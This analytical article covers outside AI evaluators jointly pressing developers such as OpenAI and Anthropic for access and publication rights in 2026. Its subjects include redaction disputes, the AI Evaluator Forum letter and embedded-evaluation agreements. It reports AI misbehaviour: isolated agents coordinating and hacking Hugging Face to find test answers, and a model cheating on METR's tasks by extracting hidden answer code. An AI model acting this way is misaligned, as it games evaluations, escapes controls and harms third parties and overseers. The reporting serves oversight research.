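# Collective action by outside AI evaluators seeking disclosure from developers

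## Who the outside evaluators are and what they ask developers to disclose

An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that tests or audits an AI developer's systems or practices without being part of the developer. Evaluators do work ranging from testing a new model on hard tasks to checking whether a company follows its own safety rules. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do similar testing in-house, and the public learns about the risks of their models mainly from the developers themselves. Outside evaluators could check those accounts, but the developers decide what evaluators may examine and, often, what they may publish. Collective action is an attempt by evaluators to change those terms together instead of negotiating one by one.

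NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports an estimate by Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. One of the most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that estimates the length of the tasks AI models can complete on their own. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its goals. SecureBio tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, and Redwood Research studies how people might lose control of AI systems. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluation organisations. Commercial testers include the security firm Irregular and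 Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. University researchers, individuals working independently and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also evaluate models.

Outside evaluators are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations and takes no fees, though developers give it model access and free usage, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR has disclosed that this support gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result.

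Most evaluators have little more access than a customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice as of December 2025 and found that only a select few received early or privileged access. The rest had "black-box" access, meaning they could send a model prompts and read its answers but could not examine its inner workings. Developers hold unreleased models, records of how they trained each model and how much computing power they used, data from systems that monitor models in use, and logs of what has gone wrong. An evaluator cannot learn much of this by testing the public product, especially when a company runs its most dangerous systems only internally.

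In 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and Redwood went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

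Evaluators also get little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model, received four, and narrowed its assessment. Under AEF-1, the Forum's published standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

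### Seeing, publishing, and having the developer publish

Disclosure is the release of information that a developer holds, either to evaluators only or to the public. People often confuse three requests for it. An evaluator may ask to see the information, ask for the right to publish what it saw and concluded, or ask the developer to publish the information.

The requests differ in what the public gets to see. If an evaluator has access but can't publish, the public gains at most some indirect reassurance. If the evaluator can publish, readers get the evidence as the evaluator selected and understood it. If the developer publishes, readers can examine the material directly, but the developer has chosen what to include. A company can also give an evaluator access and keep the reports private, or publish much of its own data without giving any evaluator access. Most disputes over publication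 are about redaction, the removal of passages from an evaluator's report at the developer's request.

METR had fairly good access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It tested the final model and a "railfree" version, read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and received answers to a questionnaire about risk as well as reports of internal incidents. But METR could not get a robust result for its main measurement, the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours, beyond what the tasks can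 measure, if it counted as success. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had chosen to share.

METR had considerable access for this work, but it was under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. They informally understood that the review covered confidentiality and not METR's judgements about risk, and METR reported changing none of its conclusions. METR also warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI's approval of this post is weak evidence of how it would have responded to damning findings.

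Five months later METR saw far more information but had to leave much of the important material out of its report. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of that data, which covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, staff surveys, counts of code written, and about 15 interviews with key employees. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) In a few cases Anthropic withheld information even from METR because it was too sensitive. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October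 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept its headline conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which they did. Better access did not bring a stronger right to publish. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

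The same investigation is relevant to the request that the developer publish. Anthropic issued a public risk report in August 2026 and let METR read a fuller private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration under way. METR could point out the gap between the two versions, but only Anthropic could publish what was missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

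Outside evaluators do not always object to redactions. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, and found the redactions justified on balance. The rights of evaluators and developers can also be combined in different ways. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies could not veto publication, but they could redact their own non-public information, and they could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of any of that information.

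### What makes a demand joint

A joint demand is a set of terms that several evaluators ask for together, as in the September 2026 public letter on minimum conditions for their work. The terms may cover any of the three requests. How much pressure the demand puts on developers depends on whether the evaluators will act on it, above all by holding out, which means refusing to work with a developer until it meets the demand.

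Parallel requests are not linked in this way. If METR asks for incident logs while SecureBio asks for more testing days, the developer can satisfy one and ignore the other, and neither evaluator's next step depends on the answer the other received. The same is true if both happen to ask for the same thing.

In a commissioned audit, the developer picks the auditor and agrees the terms with it. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, announced in September 2026, is close to this type. It provides for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working temporarily inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said it expected each partner to invest $1 billion or more over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture also has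 a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. A commissioned firm could still sign a joint demand, but doing so would put its existing contract at risk.

Employees who protest against their own company are in a different position from outside evaluators, because they already know much of what evaluators want to learn and the company needs their labour to build its products. Evaluators can withhold only their testing and whatever credibility it lends. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. This imbalance is the reason for evaluators to try acting together. Nobody appears to have built a formal model of evaluators jointly pressing a developer, so the theory has to come from economics and political science, where the parties are usually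 firms, workers or states.

In economics, a public good is something that benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Published information fits this definition well, because one reader's use leaves just as much for the next and nobody can exclude an evaluator who did nothing to obtain it. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, evaluators who publish their evidence help scientists outside the industry, anyone trying to tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, and researchers at rival companies, who learn of one another's safety methods mainly through public documents.

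Access for a single evaluator is a private benefit by comparison. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This did not give Apollo Research or a university group the same access, and others benefit only from what METR publishes. This affects evaluators' incentives, because an evaluator can negotiate access for itself and keep the benefit, whereas one that seeks public disclosure may do the work of pressing for it while those who stayed out benefit equally.

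### The developers' case for confidentiality

Anyone can use published information, which makes it a public good but also makes developers wary, since they cannot publish to safety researchers without informing competitors. Anthropic described its November redactions as aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other developers. In a statement that ETV Bharat printed in full, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, however, that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. The argument has some force, because METR itself sees faster progress as the danger. It is also convenient, since the redactions protect the company's lead, and readers who cannot see the missing passages cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

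In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that some safety information could help malicious actors, and gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper outside scrutiny, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons, for example. Some material also belongs to other people. Even METR's embedded team has no access to customer data or legally privileged information, or to the architecture of Anthropic's models.

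In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, anything an evaluator produces by using those models, and the terms of the agreement itself. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. OpenAI says these terms are meant to let it share sensitive material with assessors and review their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR considers review for accidental leaks of intellectual property very reasonable. But evaluators who cannot show one another their contracts will find it harder to work out what to ask for together.

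Developers also have reasons to limit what evaluators see. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that companies feared embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Evaluators can be attacked too, and METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

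Charnock and colleagues review the standard measures other industries use against these dangers, including on-site reading rooms, escorts, personnel screening, temporary accounts, and logs of who opened which file. Such measures can make it safer to let an evaluator see a document, but they do little to support the right to publish it. Access controls cannot protect information after publication, and the information an evaluator needs to explain a risk is sometimes what the developer considers crucial intellectual property.

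## The joint demand of September 2026 and the agreements that followed

The evaluators' joint demand came two months after the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. They were looking for the answers to tests they were supposed to solve, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

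### Two reviews inside OpenAI

METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and OpenAI agreed to let METR examine how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

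OpenAI chose the period the evaluators would examine, 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On 26 August the evaluators published a 91-page analysis, mainly about how the agents worked together on their message board, and OpenAI published its own 37-page account. The public depends largely on OpenAI's account for what happened before 7 July and in the days after 13 July.

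The evaluators stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they noted. Reuters reported that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They also acknowledged that their choices in drafting, editing and redacting were affected by a worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. Six days was also a short time for the amount of material. Mother Jones quotes the researchers as saying they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'.

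A second review, overlapping with the first, ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to try out an embedded arrangement covering OpenAI's internal monitoring. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that stayed on the premises. CNA reported on 22 October, when the results came out, that OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

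METR and Redwood had been able to disclose redactions in some previous evaluations and said they expected more transparency in future ones. The pilot therefore gave them deep access but weaker publication terms than they had for the Hugging Face report, at the same company in the same summer.

### The pledges and the letter

In early September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace the frontier of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. He said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Within days, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

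The public letter followed on 18 September. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) begin by welcoming the companies' calls for embedding, and cite posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Because several companies had already accepted the idea, the demand was mostly about terms. The signatories want every frontier AI company to embed evaluators on at least five conditions:

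1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to share where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are transparent about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak unfiltered to the board, and allow the release of findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process.
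4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings or reasonable choices of method. Evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including the same systems, data and physical spaces, and candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

The letter allows exceptions to the third and fifth conditions. Companies may redact passages only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. They may limit access only to protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. The signatories describe the list as incomplete and point to AEF-1 as one example of standard terms. However, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026)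 finds large loopholes in that standard's rules on conflicts of interest. The signatories also want embedded evaluation to complement, not replace, greater public transparency and wider access for other researchers.

More than 100 people had signed when the Forum published the letter, and the number later passed 200. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and Daniel Kokotajlo. Several signatories lead organisations that test AI systems, such as Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Owain Evans of Truthful AI and Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance of Transluce also signed. Transluce founded the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Other signatories include Charles Foster of METR's policy staff and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio.

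All of them signed in a personal capacity, so the letter did not commit any organisation. It set no deadline. It also contained no promise to refuse work on worse terms, so a developer that rejected one of the conditions could still expect evaluators to accept its invitation.

### What the companies offered in September

OpenAI published its own terms on about 22 September, four days after the letter. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports four areas for assessment and seven principles. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the areas: the company's safety cases (its arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use), its critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents of misaligned behaviour.

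OpenAI's principles and the letter both call for open methods and independent, competent assessors. They differ on access, which OpenAI wants to be proportionate and subject to legal, security and intellectual property constraints. Under the letter, a company's own intellectual property is a reason to redact a report but not to keep material from evaluators. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

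In late September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reported that the companies pledged four safety measures, including working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". It does not specify how the reviews should work, so it settled none of the letter's five conditions.

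Governments were also pressing the companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws in September, one on standards for the organisations that would employ evaluators and one creating an evaluator registry. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

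Anthropic chose Faculty as its first embedded evaluator that month, before the terms were settled. The choice seems to conflict with the letter's first condition, because Faculty's owner, Accenture, does other business with Anthropic.

Apollo Research also published its own standards. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), dated 29 September, argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators therefore need the same access as employees. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, proposed that evaluators should try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It called these principles a minimal starting point and warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked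 access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

### The October talks over publication

Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. This was more than two weeks after the letter and about a month after Amodei had spoken against such control. One of the two said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

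Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluator firms while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

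Anthropic concedes a good deal in its answer. An evaluator without a history at the company gets less freedom to publish than the letter demands, and the companies choose which evaluators can build one. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, Faculty's first embedded evaluator needs approval for its reports.

OpenAI's denial covers the text of a report but not how much evidence the company may remove. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Because OpenAI counts the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, an evaluator could fully control its conclusions and still be unable to show readers much of the evidence for them. Something similar happened to METR at Anthropic in November.

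Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Chowdhury said that without agreed standards, developers' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report.

### The dismissals and OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety while outside evaluators were still negotiating with the company. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason was that the three had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make the remaining staff more cautious with evaluators. The letter's protection from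 retaliation would not have covered the three, because it applies to evaluators, not to the employees who help them.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for these assessments, covering disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord.

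Apollo's placement is the longest of those whose length is known. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control. They will look at whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI will provide code, datasets, results from training runs and the ability to query unfinished versions of models.

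UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises the limits on Apollo's access, which covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

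Apollo will publish two reports. It can't use what employees tell it unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo considers its right to explain these limits, which it calls "meta-transparency", essential to the pilot.

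METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. The two sides have only a preliminary agreement on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

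Transluce published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

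Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

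Goodfire's arrangement is closer to a service for OpenAI. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the insides of models during training to help find and fix problems. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

### The terms against the five conditions

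The table compares the letter's conditions with the terms that evaluators, OpenAI and Anthropic have described. "None known" means that no such term has come to light.

| Evaluator | 1. Independence | 2. Several evaluators | 3. Transparency | 4. Protection from retaliation | 5. Employee-level access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI selects interviewees | One of four; studies covert subversion by models | Two public reports; can explain redactions and refused attestations | None known | No; agreed claims, models and periods only |
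| METR at OpenAI | Takes no fees; sets priorities within one training run | One of four; studies misbehaviour in that run | Publishes after redaction | None known | No; narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Takes no payment; has editorial control; OpenAI approves its staff | One of four; studies OpenAI's alignment tests | Discloses terms and refused requests; no results on internal-only models; full report goes to a board committee | Can take disputes to the board committee | No, by Transluce's own account |
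| Goodfire at OpenAI | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers | One of four; studies models' inner workings | Will publish some findings | None known | "Deep access", with no clear definition |
| METR at Anthropic | Takes no fees; controls methods and conclusions | One of at least two | Can disclose redactions; Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence in November | None known | Closest to the letter; no access to model architecture |
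| Faculty at Anthropic | Part of Accenture, which does other business with Anthropic | One of at least two | Unsettled in September; Anthropic may approve reports by new evaluators | None known | Unsettled in September |

In number, OpenAI came closest to meeting the condition that there be several evaluators. But it gave each organisation a different subject, so two evaluators will seldom have enough evidence on the same question to disagree about it. Apollo and METR overlap the most, since both look for misaligned behaviour in training.

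Evaluators can generally say that a developer has withheld something, but the developer can still withhold it. The letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests, whereas Transluce's agreement allows them for any non-public information. The ban on results about internal-only models departs further from the letter, because a company may use its most capable systems internally long before releasing them.

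Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, but OpenAI gave it to none of its four evaluators. Protection from retaliation was the demand least met. Transluce has somewhere to take a complaint, but no evaluator appears to have obtained protection from lawsuits or funding that would continue after a dispute. Transluce and METR are at less risk of losing funding because they don't take fees from the companies they assess.

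### Critics and replies

Most of the criticism in November was that OpenAI had promised more than it delivered. thezvi welcomed the agreements as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners, but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. The placements are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they talk to. thezvi noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord without mentioning the pledge.

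The three dismissed researchers also thought OpenAI had retreated on access. Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements, and asking colleagues why these conversations were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He said nobody had a good answer. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Korbak calling the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. The three had a quarrel with their former employer, but they had first-hand knowledge, and the evaluators' published terms support their main point.

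Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, focused on conversations with employees, who can show outsiders what they are missing. Von Arx thought that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission for these conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This requirement seriously weakens an investigation of misconduct, since an employee with something to report may not want the employer to know. It matters less for Transluce's review of test quality, where the evidence is mostly in documents and transcripts.

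Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators examine and can give each of them different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The published agreements do differ in length, from six weeks to four months, and in what evaluators may see.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can follow a process to obtain statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, wrote that the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This may well be true of model checkpoints and training data, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Slack. The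 lack of standards is also a weaker excuse than it sounds, because the Forum had published AEF-1 almost a year earlier and the letter two months earlier.

Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's and described the pilot as a first step. Apollo has since become more critical in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo accused OpenAI of narrowing the pilot, possibly too far for Apollo to determine whether models act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The report is brief, but if it is accurate, OpenAI has reduced a scope that Apollo already considered too small for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo had started the work despite that concern,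 less than seven weeks after publishing its principles.

### What the letter changed

The commitment to embed evaluators predated the letter. Altman made his pledge six days before it, and Amodei made his earlier still, both after the revelations about Hugging Face. The accord then publicly obliged the companies to use outside evaluators, and OpenAI referred to the accord when explaining its agreements. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control. The suit came too late to affect terms OpenAI had already negotiated, but it arose from the same political pressure.

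The letter could still have improved the terms. The term it most plausibly improved is the promise that OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, which closely matches the letter's demand for unfiltered communication with boards and goes beyond a promise of employee-like access. But Transluce helped lead the Forum and its senior staff signed the letter, so it might have asked for the same thing even without the letter.

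The right to disclose redactions is weaker evidence. It improved on the July pilot, but METR and Redwood had already used it in their August report on Hugging Face. Using several evaluators was not new either, since OpenAI had worked with a number of outside assessors before 2026.

Anthropic's shift on editorial control between 5 and 8 October is harder to interpret. The evaluators in the talks could cite a letter signed by many of their peers, but they could also quote Amodei's own words. Both had been public for weeks when the companies were still asking for strict control. Something in the talks may have changed Anthropic's position, such as the importance of a particular evaluator to the company.

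The differences between the agreements are also evidence against the joint demand having had a large effect. The signatories addressed every frontier developer in the same terms, yet METR obtained nearly employee-level access at Anthropic and access to a single training run at OpenAI. A common letter can't explain that difference, which must come from the companies or from what each negotiated with METR. Critics of OpenAI's agreements also mostly judged them against Altman's promise rather than the Forum's conditions.

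The pattern across the five conditions fits this reading. Evaluators made progress, at least on paper, where company leaders had already made public commitments, as on editorial control and access. They made almost none on retaliation, which the reported pledges did not cover. If the letter itself had exerted much pressure, the effect should have been clearest on retaliation. The evidence is thin, though, because most of the contracts are private and nobody has published drafts from before and after 18 September.

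The letter may have more influence on people who write rules. Its signatories asked for conditions that governments or standards bodies could codify and enforce. A regulator could impose such conditions on a developer even if no evaluator had been willing to refuse work over them. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. California's experts were considering whether to require embedded evaluators, and the EU's AI Office is gathering advice on the subject through the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop.

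## When a developer has reason to give in

Evaluators' leverage depends on how much a developer would lose by refusing a demand compared with what it would lose by disclosing. A developer that keeps its incident logs from evaluators may lose their endorsement and attract suspicion. If it hands the logs over, it may face embarrassment, extra work and leaks to competitors. Leverage therefore varies with what evaluators ask for and when they ask. The same group could have a lot of leverage when it asks to read incident logs and almost none when it asks a developer to publish its training methods.

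The September letter put little at stake for a developer that refused, because no signatory promised to turn down work. The argument that a small group could get more by holding out has four premises:

1. The developer wants outside credibility that it cannot supply itself.
2. Few evaluators can supply it.
3. Those evaluators will withhold it together.
4. What the developer would lose exceeds what disclosure would cost it.

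If all four premises are true, the developer does better by agreeing. Whether evaluators would withhold their work together depends largely on free-riding among them, and the other three premises depend on the developer's situation.

### Whether developers need outside credibility

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says outside assessments can check a developer's own tests, try different methods, and add expertise the developer lacks. A developer could get new methods and expertise by hiring people, but a check by its own employees will not convince everyone. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has worked in other industries. They say that users, investors, insurers and policymakers, among others, need a reliable way to verify a company's safeguards.

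Demand for such checks rose quickly in 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that evaluators had occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry only two months before, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were now seeking their support. Proposals to slow AI development could add to the demand, since rivals that agree to slow down have little reason to trust one another to do so. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), from the legislators behind the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California, called on developers to agree on a framework for pacing their work that third parties could verify.

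A sceptic can answer that the industry grew to be worth trillions of dollars while outside evaluation remained a quiet field. Outside tests may also be less informative than they seem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that the problem gets worse as tests move from single models to groups of agents. An investor who knows this will put little weight on a favourable evaluation, so the developer would lose little by doing without one. The Forum treats outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, and accepts that sufficiently independent teams inside a company can do some of the same work.

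This argument is good for routine tests before a release but weaker for investigations of past incidents. The evaluators who went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach were reading transcripts to find out what the agents had done, which does not require predicting how models will behave elsewhere. OpenAI had been slow to notice what its own models were doing, so an account with no outside check would have convinced fewer people. Developers probably need outside credibility most after an incident, or when they make promises to rivals and regulators. Evaluators would have more leverage if they made a joint demand within weeks of an incident than if they made it a year later.

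### How many evaluators must hold out

The Forum agrees that evaluators are scarce. It reports that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that few people combine testing skill with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. But scarcity gives a group leverage only if the developer can't find enough evaluators outside it.

Suppose that *n* evaluators are qualified, the developer needs *k* of them, and *m* hold out. The developer runs short only if the *n* − *m* who remain are fewer than *k*, so the demand has force only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 evaluators hold out. The invented numbers below show how much depends on the developer's needs.

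| Qualified evaluators (*n*) | Evaluators the developer needs (*k*) | Smallest hold-out that bites |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 12 | 10 | 3 |
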